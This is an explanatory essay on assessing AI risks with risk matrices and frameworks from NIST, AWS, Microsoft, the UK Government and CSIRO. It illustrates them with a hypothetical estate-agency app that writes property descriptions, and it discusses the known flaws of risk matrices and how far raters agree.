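| 1 | Rare | Below 5% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5% to 20% |
| 3 | Possible | 20% to 50% |
| 4 | Likely | 50% to 80% |
| 5 | Almost certain | Above 80% |

These probabilities have no time period attached, so the team has to choose one. For a single description, all three of the agency's events are "rare", even before safeguards. Over a year, if leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 86% before safeguards ("almost certain") and 4.9% after ("rare"). The chance of at least one invented feature over a year is practically 100% both before and after safeguards.

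The impact table rates many harms by amount. For example, an extra cost to citizens is negligible below £1,000 and catastrophic above £100,000. But it isn't clear whether this means the cost to each citizen or the total. Suppose a public housing body used the condominium application and every invented feature cost a buyer £300. The cost to each buyer would be negligible, but the total would be £120,000 a year before safeguards, which is catastrophic, and £18,000 after them, which is moderate.

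For a loss of privacy, which the toolkit lists as non-quantifiable, the team would consult experts and stakeholders. If they chose an impact of 4, the yearly scores would be:

| Event | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Invented features, cost to each buyer | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Invented features, cost to all buyers | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Private details leaked | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

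If the team counted only the harm to each buyer, the software that catches 85% of the inventions would appear to achieve nothing. The course text's matrix does show the improvement, because its likelihood categories count events instead of giving the chance of at least one. A team using the UK scores for a system with many outputs should therefore base the impact score on total harm, or the scores may not show the effect of its safeguards.

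The toolkit then has four options for dealing with a risk: avoid it, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. One of its suggestions for poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and must check them. The UK Government classes this as a transfer. The warning may protect the organisation and will lead some people to check. But a buyer who travels to see an invented balcony bears that loss with or without the transfer, so the transfer alone shouldn't lower the buyer's risk level.

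### Microsoft's harms, with and without scores

Under Microsoft's impact assessment guide, a team lists potential harms for each stakeholder, using prompts based on Microsoft's AI principles. It then looks for a requirement in the company's Responsible AI Standard that would reduce each harm, and devises its own safeguards for any harms that are left. The guide has no scores or risk matrix.

In the hospital example, patients from low-income backgrounds may have a history of short stays because they couldn't afford longer ones. The system could learn to predict short stays for such patients even when they are seriously ill, so they could lose access to a bed. The team considers requirements on quality of service and on allocation of resources, and chooses the second because the system allocates beds. The team plans to test the data and the system for disparities affecting this group, and to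 reconsider the design if it finds any.

The guide also requires teams to report "sensitive uses" to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. These include uses that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, threaten human rights, or cause physical or psychological injury. The hospital team decides that all the uses it has thought of are sensitive and submits the system for review.

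Under this rule, a team can't avoid outside review by rating a grave harm as unlikely, which is an advantage when the people doing the rating also want to release the product. But without scores, a team with 30 harms and time to work on five has little help in choosing. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, a training unit on generative AI, recommends the guide but adds a step in which the team assesses the likelihood and impact of each harm and puts the most likely and damaging ones first.

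In harms modelling, a separate method from Microsoft, the team rates the potential for each type of harm as low, moderate or high based on its severity, scale, probability and frequency. In Microsoft's sample table, three of the ten types have high potential (emotional or psychological distress, privacy loss and manipulation), two have moderate potential and five have low potential. Microsoft describes this as a qualitative assessment for setting priorities, so the team assigns the levels by judgement, not by formula.

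Rating severity and scale separately addresses the difficulty in the Australian table. The leak about the stroke would be high in severity and low in scale. The team still has to combine the two ratings into one level, but readers can at least see both ratings and the disagreement over how much one person's suffering should count.

C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for tracing the origin of images and other media, rated similar factors for its own standard. According to C2PA's *Harms Modelling*, its taskforce consulted experts and then outside groups, including people whom the harms might affect disproportionately. The taskforce also considered initial adoption, wide adoption and ongoing maintenance as separate scenarios. An assessment of the condominium application could use the same scenarios, since an error rate that is tolerable in a trial with 500 descriptions may not be at 20,000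 a year.

### CSIRO's question bank

The tools described so far depend on somebody thinking of the right events. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO addressed this with a bank of 245 questions arranged under the eight Australian AI ethics principles. The questions have three levels, for executives, managers and developers, and cover the stages of a system's life. People answer yes or no and must supply evidence.

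A broad question for an executive leads to more detailed ones for managers and developers. For the condominium application, an executive might be asked whether the agency protects personal data, a manager whether someone is responsible for the filter, and a developer whether anyone has tested it on old medical notes. (These questions are illustrations, not quotations from the question bank.) An executive's "yes" would look doubtful if the developer had answered "no". Lee and colleagues say a main benefit of this structure is that it prevents isolated assessments.

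A "no" to a question in the question bank shows that a safeguard is missing, but not how often the event would happen or how much harm it would do. The question bank is therefore most useful before the matrix, for finding events, and again afterwards, for checking that the safeguards assumed in the residual ratings exist. Answering all 245 questions also takes a lot of work. CSIRO warns that risk assessment can draw attention and resources away from reducing the risks, as it would if a small agency answered every question before installing a privacy filter.

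### Who decides what is acceptable

In AWS's procedure, the organisation decides after the final summary which risk levels are acceptable. NIST calls this risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST expects organisations to follow existing rules for their sector and to define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people can't resolve how much risk to tolerate.

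The agency can release the condominium application with its safeguards only if it accepts Medium risks, because the invented features and the discouraging wording are both rated Medium. In the course text's matrix, an event of moderate severity is rated below Medium only if it happens less than once a decade. To meet that threshold, the agency would have to make invented features another 600 times rarer, which probably means not using the application at all.

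Comparing the application with the existing process would help. NIST says that managing the risk of a system meant to assist or replace people requires some baseline of human performance, though it admits that such a baseline is difficult to set systematically. If the agency's copywriters used to invent a feature in 1% of descriptions, or 200 a year, the application's 60 would be an improvement. If they did so in 0.1%, or 20 a year, the application would save the agency money on writing but expose buyers to three times as many errors.

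The UK Government wants departments to set their "risk appetite" before they plan safeguards, preferably with approval from the departmental board. This order seems better than AWS's, because a team that sets the limit after seeing its results may be tempted to choose one it has already met. The toolkit's five levels of appetite are averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. A department can choose a different level for each category, so it could be eager about new technology and averse to unfairness.

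The UK Government calls defining this appetite the most challenging part of the work, and its examples show why. It asks for "clearly defined and measurable levels" but describes them in words. A department with a minimal appetite for fairness risks accepts a "low chance" of any repercussion for people's rights, and a cautious one accepts "little chance" of a significant impact. A department can't tell from either phrase whether a score of 15 is acceptable. It has to set a numerical limit itself, and the toolkit encourages departments to replace the examples with their own.

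NIST's phrase "readiness to bear the risk" also doesn't distinguish between accepting a risk and bearing it. The agency decides to accept the risk of a leak, but the past occupant bears most of it. NIST recognises that residual risk directly affects users and communities, and wants providers to document this risk so that users know about it. Documentation helps a buyer, who can read a warning on the website and phone the agency, but not a past occupant who has no reason to visit the website.

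When a system misses a release criterion, AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* calls for reviewing with stakeholders whether the business objectives still justify releasing it, given the residual risks. For the condominium application, the agency would have to invite someone to speak for past occupants, because they are unlikely to know about the review.

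## How far the risk levels can be trusted

Risk analysts have long doubted that a higher level in a risk matrix means a bigger risk, and their doubts predate the use of these matrices for AI. The people who decide whether to release the condominium application would probably work from the summary, which rates the remaining risk as Medium for veracity, Low for privacy and Medium for fairness, and they would assume that a higher level does mean a bigger risk.

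### What Cox proved

The best-known critique comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, who compared the levels in a matrix with risk as a quantity, usually frequency times severity. He found four limitations:

- **Poor resolution:** A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.
- **Errors:** A matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher level.
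- **Poor use of resources:** The levels are not a sound basis for dividing money among safeguards.
- **Ambiguity:** Severity categories need subjective interpretation, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

The errors come from the shape of the table. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, explains this with a graph of probability against severity. All the points with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curves cut across the cells. No choice of levels can make the cells match the curves exactly.

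Cox then worked out how consistent a matrix can be. He required that every risk in the top level be larger than every risk in the bottom level, that a small change never move a risk straight from bottom to top, and that equal risks get equal levels as far as the matrix allows. For a 3×3 or 4×4 matrix with three levels, only one arrangement meets all three conditions. The lowest level fills the whole row and column for the lowest categories, the highest level fills the opposite corner (one cell in a 3×3 matrix, four in a 4×4), and the middle level fills the rest.

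The matrix in *Foundations of Responsible AI* has fifteen cells and five levels, so this arrangement doesn't apply to it, but we can check the first condition. The largest Very Low risk could be an event of very low severity that happens 100 times a year. The Critical event most likely to fall below it is an extreme one that happens once a decade. The order is right if the extreme event is at least 1,000 times as bad. That seems reasonable for veracity, where the scale runs from negligible hallucination to irreversible harm, so a team can trust the difference between Very Low and Critical.

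### Two events in the wrong order

The levels in between are less reliable. Suppose the estate agency rates its own losses of $1,000 per event as low severity and those of $10,000 as moderate.

| Event | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected loss a year | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement about a lease leads to a settlement | 0.2 (possible) | $10,000 (moderate) | $2,000 | Medium |
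| A wrong floor area leads to a refund | 90 (possible) | $1,000 (low) | $90,000 | Low |

The second event costs the agency 45 times as much but gets the lower risk level, because "possible" covers everything from once a decade to 100 times a year. Events that happen 0.2 times a year and 90 times a year therefore get the same likelihood rating.

Published standards can produce the same mistake. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second, but it is rated Medium while the second is rated High.

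Cox's most worrying result is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking hazards less accurately than a coin toss, when the more frequent hazards are less severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain this with a 2×2 matrix in which two low ratings make a Low risk, two high ratings make a High risk, and one of each makes a Medium risk. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and that every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 has a risk (frequency times severity) of 0.09 and is rated Medium. One with 0.375 on both scales has a risk of about 0.14 but is rated Low. In this example, every Medium hazard is a smaller risk than every Low one.

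Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because organisations have already worked to make the worst hazards rare. They tested the idea on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the matrix put the levels in the right order, though the Low level covered a 1,000-fold range of risks. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. The result is mildly reassuring, but the severities were judgements, on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

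Finer categories greatly reduce the problem. When two events are both "possible" in the course text's matrix, the one rated Low can be a risk up to 1,000 times larger than the one rated Medium. Suppose a team divided "possible" into three bands, each covering a tenfold range, did the same for severity, and raised the level by one for each step on either scale. No risk could then outrank one more than ten times larger, and the refunds would rank above the lease settlements. Clear labels also help. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total, found that people understood matrices with uneven steps better when the labels showed those steps, but the matrices did not always work better than plain text.

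Even with finer bands, a small difference near a boundary can change the risk level. In the course text's matrix, an event of major severity is Low if it happens once in 11 years and High if it happens once in nine, and few teams could tell those two rates apart. Krisper would therefore drop matrices altogether. Analysts would instead estimate a range for each input, simulate many possible outcomes, and compare the resulting losses with what the organisation will tolerate. This would work well for the agency's refunds, which are sums of money. It would be much harder for a past occupant's distress, and a simulation based on a made-up monetary value for it could look more exact than it is.

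### One event or three

A risk level also depends on how broadly the assessor defines the event. Suppose the application gives buyers the wrong opening hours for a building's shared facilities 120 times a year, and the severity is low. More than 100 times a year is "frequent", so the risk is Medium. If a colleague records the same 120 errors as three separate events, with 40 each for the gym, the pool and the laundry room, each event is "possible" and its risk is Low.

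*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that developers of very general AI could borrow from other industries, notes that describing risks in more detail produces more risks with lower ratings. Ratings can therefore be compared only if all the risks are described in about the same detail.

If severity stays the same, splitting an event can lower its level but never raise it. A team that wants to release its product therefore has a reason to split events, and NIST warns that people can game risk measurements. A team can also lower the level unintentionally, because AWS has teams rate each stakeholder separately. If it divided buyers into first-time buyers, investors and people moving house, it might again find only 40 errors for each group.

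Some splits are useful, such as recording wheelchair users separately because a false claim about a lift harms them more. The team can guard against unhelpful splits by also rating events together when they have the same cause and similar severity. For example, if the wrong opening hours all come from one outdated timetable, the 120 errors belong in one record. There won't always be an obvious grouping, so the team should write down why it chose the one it did.

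### Eight High events look like one

Under AWS's rule, the summary shows only the highest level in each dimension. Suppose veracity has eight events of major severity, each expected once every two years. Each is rated High, so the summary is High. If the agency eliminates seven of them, it can expect one such event every two years instead of four a year, but the summary stays High.

This could lead a team to work on the wrong things. If privacy had a single High event, fixing it would improve the summary, while fixing seven veracity events would not. A new version of the application could also add seven High events to a dimension that already had one, and anyone who read only the summary would miss the change.

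Adding up the levels would not solve the problem, because no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. An ISO standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues lists this as a limitation of matrices. Averaging would be worse, because it could hide one Critical event among nine Very Low ones. AWS's rule at least keeps the worst event visible, and the individual ratings are still available. The simplest improvement is to print the number of events beside the level, so that the agency's work changes "High (8)" to "High (1)".

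The levels also don't account for what a safeguard costs or how much it would reduce the risk. A High event might cost $200,000 to fix, while a Medium one might take an afternoon. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that even when safeguards are ranked by their benefits, working down the list until the money runs out may not give the best set if those benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, the agency's two best safeguards might rely on the same property database and fail together whenever it is wrong. The agency might do better to replace one of them with a slightly weaker safeguard that doesn't use the database.

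### Comparing one dimension with another

The agency's summary rates both veracity and fairness as Medium, but nothing in the procedure shows that the two risks are about equally serious. The team wrote a separate severity scale for each dimension. In a "moderate" veracity event, a buyer loses a day or a few hundred dollars, while a "moderate" fairness event discourages a group of buyers. These harms have no common unit, but the team treated them as equal by giving them the same label and using the same matrix for both.

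Large studies have this difficulty too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on one severity scale. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Taken literally, the first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000. The pilot version's financial threshold of $10 billion would have equated one death with $10,000. The researchers raised it because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, a reason unrelated to the value of a life. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

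One argument for a common scale is that an organisation with a limited budget has to choose between addressing a veracity problem and addressing a fairness problem, whether or not the two problems can be measured in the same unit. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* accepts that setting priorities always involves value judgements and that no single answer is correct. Cox asks for careful explanations of the judgements built into a risk matrix.

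The agency could test its judgements by showing the two "moderate" descriptions to buyers, including members of the groups affected, and asking which harm they would prefer to avoid. If most would rather lose a few hundred dollars than have a description put them off a neighbourhood, the fairness event belongs higher on its scale. Without a check like this, it is safer to compare levels only within a dimension.

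### The people who do the rating

The examples so far assume the team knows how often an event happens and how bad it is. Often somebody has to judge these, and people's judgments differ. Britain's National Health Service wants risk matrices to give consistent results when staff from different professions use them, but the ISO standard warns of significant variation between raters.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for AI outputs. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising, each psychiatrist independently rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of the potential harm and the likelihood that someone would act on harmful content.

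The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. It was 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise these values only to 0.406 and 0.366.

The severity and likelihood ratings also had a correlation of 0.914. The psychiatrists seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and used it for both ratings. This is a problem for any matrix that relies on judgement, because a second scale adds little if it records the same opinion as the first.

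The three psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Across all eight factors, one scored answers higher than the strictest psychiatrist did in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. In interviews, one described looking first for direct harm, another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. They disagreed more about answers involving suicide or hallucinations than about those involving attention deficit disorder. More practice with the scales would probably not remove these differences, and an average of the three scores may not reflect any of the psychiatrists' views.

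This was a small study in one profession, and the psychiatrists rated single answers, not a whole product. The low figures may also be partly because the answers were similar, since the intraclass correlation falls when the items being rated differ little. The average deviation was only about half a point, but even a small disagreement can change the risk level in a matrix. If one assessor calls a "possible" event moderate and another calls it major, the level changes from Medium to High.

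A larger panel helps, but some uncertainty remains. Saeri and colleagues ran their survey in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi technique, in which experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, this technique is usually more accurate for near-term forecasts and known quantities than a plain average or an unstructured discussion. The experts in the survey showed how unsure they were by spreading 100 percentage points over the five severity levels.

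The top five risks had almost the same average severity, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Yet the experts' average probability of a catastrophe within five years, without extra safeguards, was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. The experts also disagreed most about these extreme outcomes. A matrix with one severity category for each risk would not have shown the difference or the disagreement.

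Bias can raise or lower risk ratings. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Inside companies, bias is more likely to lower ratings. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that a high rating can delay a release or require more spending on safeguards, and that people tend to be optimistic about their own projects. The paper doesn't measure the size of this effect.

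Murphy and Matthews propose replacing intuitive scores with 64 observable factors, such as how sensitive the data is and whether anyone has tested for bias. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for each relevant factor. A system with many users and sensitive, valuable data would score at least 4 for the impact of a data leak. An auditor could check such a score, which is an advantage over an intuitive one.

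The proposal is untested, as Murphy and Matthews acknowledge, and some of the old problems remain. For example, splitting one factor into two would still add a point. Murphy and Matthews also suggest multiplying likelihood and impact by (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5), with effectiveness rated from 1 to 5. A team that gave its own safeguards a 5 would get a risk of zero, however bad the event.

CSIRO recommends concrete measurements, which are better than ratings when they are available. Without them, assessors can at least rate each event on their own before discussing it, and record every rating with its reasons. The psychiatrists' reasons were more informative than their average score because they showed what the psychiatrists disagreed about.

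### Setting priorities and accepting risks

Wilkinson and David (2009) argue in *Back to Basics* that risk matrices are for comparing risks to decide which to reduce first, not for judging whether a single risk is tolerable. AWS's procedure uses the levels for both, because the organisation also decides which levels it will accept.

Mistakes in the risk levels matter less when a team is only setting priorities. If the agency deals with the lease settlements before the refunds, it loses some money but can still get to the refunds later. If it has decided to accept every Low risk, it may never deal with the refunds. It could also meet a limit of "nothing above Low" by splitting the risk of wrong opening hours into three records, each rated Low. A measured threshold, such as no more than one invented feature in 300 descriptions, is a better basis for deciding whether to release.

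The case for using matrices to set priorities is fairly strong. NIST argues that organisations can't eliminate every risk and should put their resources where the risk is highest. Julian Talbot (2018) grants that matrices have many limitations, but values them for keeping a workshop on track and starting a discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* lists their faults but still strongly recommends them. A small estate agency is also unlikely to run the simulations that Krisper prefers, and without a matrix it might fix whichever errors its staff happened to remember.

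*Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests replacing likelihood with vulnerability for events whose likelihood nobody can sensibly estimate, such as advertisements for flats that don't exist. Vulnerability depends mainly on how well existing safeguards would prevent or limit the event. If anyone can open an account and nobody checks who owns a flat, the agency's vulnerability is high, and the team can establish that without guessing how many fraudsters will try.

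## Applying the dimensions to generative AI systems

A program that compares photographs of faces can make two kinds of mistake. It can match two different people, or it can fail to match two pictures of the same person. A team could list the harmful events that follow from either mistake in an afternoon. These events are harder to list for a system that writes text, because it can make any mistake that words can express. The condominium application, for example, could invent a balcony, a flood in 1998 or a ban on pianos, and each would harm someone different.

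In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume known as the Generative AI Profile, NIST accepts that some risks of generative AI are unknown and that others are hard to estimate because the users, uses, inputs and outputs vary so much. Even requests with the same meaning can produce different text. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the service card for one of Amazon's language models, small changes to a prompt's wording or the order of its examples can change the response.

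The ten dimensions give a team a fixed set of headings but not a complete list of the events under them, so the team needs a rule for when to stop adding events. A practical rule is to stop when new examples no longer require a new safeguard or test. An invented balcony and an invented garage both require a check against the property record, so one entry can cover them. The ban on pianos needs its own entry because the property record doesn't contain the building's rules.

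### The same flaw in different uses

An invented fact can be a serious fault or what the user wanted, depending on the task. Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert after a search summary wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. But if a novelist asked for a draft chapter about a disgraced fiddler, inventing a conviction would be appropriate.

NIST notes that falsehoods are mostly a problem in text, since people may want invented content in audio, images and video. Whether a falsehood is a problem seems to depend more on how the output is used than on its medium. A generated photograph that adds a sea view to a flat misleads a buyer as much as a false sentence would, and readers don't mind that a short story is untrue.

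Whether a generalisation about a group of people is an adverse event also depends on the use. One practical use of generative AI listed in Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the generative era* is asking a model which of two product descriptions would appeal more to Florida retirees. The model can't answer without generalising about older people. A similar generalisation ("perfect for young professionals") was an adverse event in the condominium application. In market research the user has asked for the generalisation, but it may still be a stereotype from which the user learns nothing about real retirees.

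Whether unpredictability is desirable also depends on the task. Customers of Amazon's model can set its "temperature" between 0 and 1. At 0, the same prompt produces almost the same response every time, and at 1 the responses vary more. A team looking for ten different slogans would want a high setting, while an estate agency stating a service charge would want a low one.

AWS gives veracity more weight for generative systems than for traditional machine learning. This is a sensible default for systems that produce factual claims, but a team using generative AI to write slogans could reasonably spend most of its effort on other dimensions.

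### NIST's twelve risks

The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST links each one to its characteristics of trustworthy AI, but so generously that the links don't narrow things down much. It links "safe" to ten of the twelve risks, and the average risk has between three and four characteristics. Choosing one main AWS dimension for each risk, where there is one, is more useful for deciding who should deal with it. The choice takes some judgement:

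| NIST's risk | What it covers | Closest AWS dimension | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safety | Good |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated | Veracity | Good |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm | Safety | Good |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | Privacy | Good |
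| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that models require | None | Poor |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse results for some groups, or outputs that are too alike | Fairness | Good for bias, poor for homogenisation |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, needless distrust, emotional entanglement | Transparency | Poor |
| Information integrity | False or misleading information on a large scale | Veracity if accidental, safety if deliberate | Partial |
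| Information security | Cyberattacks that use AI, and attacks on AI systems | Safety for attacks that use AI, security for attacks on it | Good once split |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | Governance | Poor |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent | Safety | Good |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software of unclear origin or quality | Governance | Good |

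AWS does not list environmental impact as a dimension of responsible AI. It can fall under "safe" in NIST's framework, because NIST's definition of the term covers the environment, while AWS's does not. NIST cites an estimate that training a single language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco, and adds that there is no agreed method for estimating such impacts. An estate agency that rents a model has little control over its training but can decide how much to use the model. NIST cites a study in which generating text took more energy than classifying it, so the agency could use a simple classifier to find incomplete property records and use the language model only for writing.

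Intellectual property could go under several dimensions, but none is a convincing fit. NIST links it to fairness, privacy, and accountability and transparency. AWS put copyright under governance when it compared two marketing projects, but gives intellectual property a separate heading in the Nova 2 Lite card. Suppose the condominium application copies two paragraphs from a rival agency's brochure. The description may be accurate, safe and equally welcoming to everyone, but the rival still has a complaint. A team that applied the ten definitions literally could easily miss this event. The simplest solution is to add two rows to the assessment, one for the environment and one for intellectual property.

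Human-AI configuration is hard to assess because the fault may lie in how a person uses the output. An estate agent who has read 200 descriptions without finding an error may approve the next 200 unread. NIST calls this automation bias and says it can worsen confabulation and bias. Labelling the text as machine-written wouldn't help, since the agent already knows that it is. A team can record the habit as a hazard and raise its likelihood estimate for every event the agent was supposed to catch. Emotional entanglement can harm a user even when everything the system writes is true. It hardly matters for property descriptions, but an assessment of a companion chatbot would need a separate record for it.

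Homogenisation is hard to detect from a single output. If the application calls every flat "sun-drenched", sellers of the sunniest flats lose an advantage, even though no group of sellers fares worse than another.

Bias fits well under fairness, but NIST points out that it can be hard to say when a disparity is a harm, because harm implies a comparison with some baseline and people disagree about which to use. NIST therefore picks examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system. Suppose Spanish-speaking owners used to write their own descriptions, and the application now writes better ones for them but even better ones for everybody else. Because sellers compete for the same buyers, the Spanish-speaking owners may get fewer enquiries than before, which would make them worse off even by NIST's cautious test. The team would have to measure enquiries as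 well as the quality of the text.

Robustness, controllability and explainability are not the main dimension for any of the twelve risks. This supports the view that controllability and explainability mostly change the likelihood or severity of other events. Robustness is missing partly because the profile covers only what is new or worse with generative AI. It therefore leaves out ordinary software failures, such as producing an empty description from an upside-down form. A team that checked only the twelve risks would miss such failures, and NIST tells organisations to keep using its general framework as well.

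The profile's list is less dated than its remarks about likelihood. In July 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, and it left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Models have become far more capable since then, so a team should look for newer evidence on dangerous capabilities. Amazon covers these capabilities in a separate framework for its most advanced models.

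### How a risk review reversed AWS's ranking

In October 2025, AWS published its comparison of the two marketing projects, which ranks them by cost of delay divided by job size. The cost of delay is the sum of three scores, each from 1 to 5, for direct value, timeliness and the opportunities the project creates.

| | Product descriptions | Advertising images |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 |
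| Job size before the risk review | 2 | 2 |
| Score before | 3.5 | 5 |
| Job size after the risk review | 3 | 5 |
| Score after | 2.3 | 2 |

The images were well ahead at first, largely because the marketing team had a campaign planned for that quarter. AWS then reviewed both projects under its eight headings and gave each concern a severity from S to XL:

| Dimension | Product descriptions | Advertising images |
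|---|---|---|
| Fairness | L | L |
| Explainability | No risks identified | No risks identified |
| Privacy and security | L | L |
| Safety | M | L |
| Controllability | S | L |
| Veracity and robustness | M | L |
| Governance | M | L |
| Transparency | S | S |

The descriptions need fairly standard guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs), governance and a way to collect customer feedback. The images need more advanced guardrails with human oversight, as well as a more expensive model and some preliminary research. AWS explains that guardrails for images are less mature, and that people notice a badly made picture more than a clumsy sentence.

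AWS calls the table illustrative, so the individual ratings matter less than how the team would arrive at them. The "No risks identified" entries under explainability are the least convincing. A customer with an allergy might ask why a soap is described as "nut-free", and the shop would need to trace the claim. For the images, AWS requires "image source attribution" under governance, which seems to call for similar tracing. In the transparency entry for the images, AWS tells the team to disclose that "descriptions" are AI-generated. This looks like a copying error, and it shows how easily a team can fill in a cell without thinking about the project.

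A bigger weakness of the formula is that risk affects the score mainly through the work of building safeguards, so a danger that nobody knows how to reduce might add nothing to the job size. Suppose a third project was a chatbot that gave tenants legal advice, and no available safeguard would catch its worst errors. With no safeguards to build, its job size could stay at 2, and it might rank first. AWS lets a team treat a project with many high-priority risks as more complex, but someone has to remember to do it. It would be safer to remove any project with an unacceptable residual risk before calculating the scores.

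### What Amazon's service cards report

A company that builds on a rented model can look up the supplier's test results. Amazon tests its Nova models with public and private benchmarks, human reviewers, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Nova 2 Lite card, which covers the release current in December 2025, has sections for all of AWS's dimensions but gives figures for only two of them:

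| Dimension | What AWS tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6,400 prompts that try to elicit harmful responses, for example about self-harm | Safe responses to over 98% |
| Safety (toxic content) | 8,500 prompts involving insults, hate symbols and similar material | Safe responses to over 95% |
| Fairness | 1,400 prompts that try to elicit biased responses | Safe responses to 95.8% |
| Veracity | General knowledge, on several datasets | "Perform well", with no figure |
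| Robustness | Small changes to each prompt that keep its meaning | No figure |
| The other six | Safeguards and procedures, but no test results | None |

The model's 2% failure rate in the first test applies to prompts that AWS wrote to provoke bad responses. It doesn't mean that 2% of property descriptions, or 400 a year, would be harmful, because few estate agents will ask about self-harm. If 1 request in 1,000 was a provocation of this kind and the model failed on 2% of those, the agency would get a harmful response to 1 request in 50,000, or about once every two and a half years. The agency would have to find out for itself how often people make such requests, since the supplier can measure only how often the model fails on them.

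The fairness result has a similar limit. A model can refuse requests to write stereotypes and still describe some neighbourhoods less warmly than others without being asked. The card also omits confidence intervals, which *Foundations of Responsible AI* recommends including with metrics. With 1,400 prompts, a result of 95.8% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 95% to 97%, provided the prompts are a fair sample of such requests.

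The results may not apply to users of some languages. The model supports over 200 languages, but AWS intends its guardrails for only 15 of them. Those 15 include Spanish but not Vietnamese, so the agency would have to run its own tests before accepting forms in Vietnamese.

The agency most wants a figure for veracity. AWS leaves customers to measure this, because they know best which prompts and responses represent their use. In its example, a product catalogue, a reviewer counts a description as effective if it doesn't contradict the facts in the prompt, contains nothing toxic or unsafe, includes all the key information, and reads well. In the sample output, some bin bags are "a great option for food waste disposal", and AWS judges the description effective. But AWS also writes that the catalogue's readers want "unembellished" descriptions, and "great" is an embellishment. None of the criteria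 mentions embellishment, so a small fault like this is easy to miss.

Two applications with the same purpose may still need separate tests. AWS compares two tools that email a summary of a meeting. One works from an audio transcript and must handle transcription errors, while the other works from typed notes and must handle participants who disagree about what mattered. An error rate for one wouldn't apply to the other, even if both used the same model. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 800 measures of AI ethics principles and finds, more broadly, that people develop and use them without paying enough attention to where they fit in an AI system.

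AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2025) is the card for an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. An adverse event here can be an action, such as submitting the wrong health-benefits application for an employee. The agent blocked 96.4% of harmful prompts in one test and 99.5% of prompts about spreading stereotypes in another. AWS trained it to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages, a form of prompt injection, but doesn't guarantee it will resist every attack.

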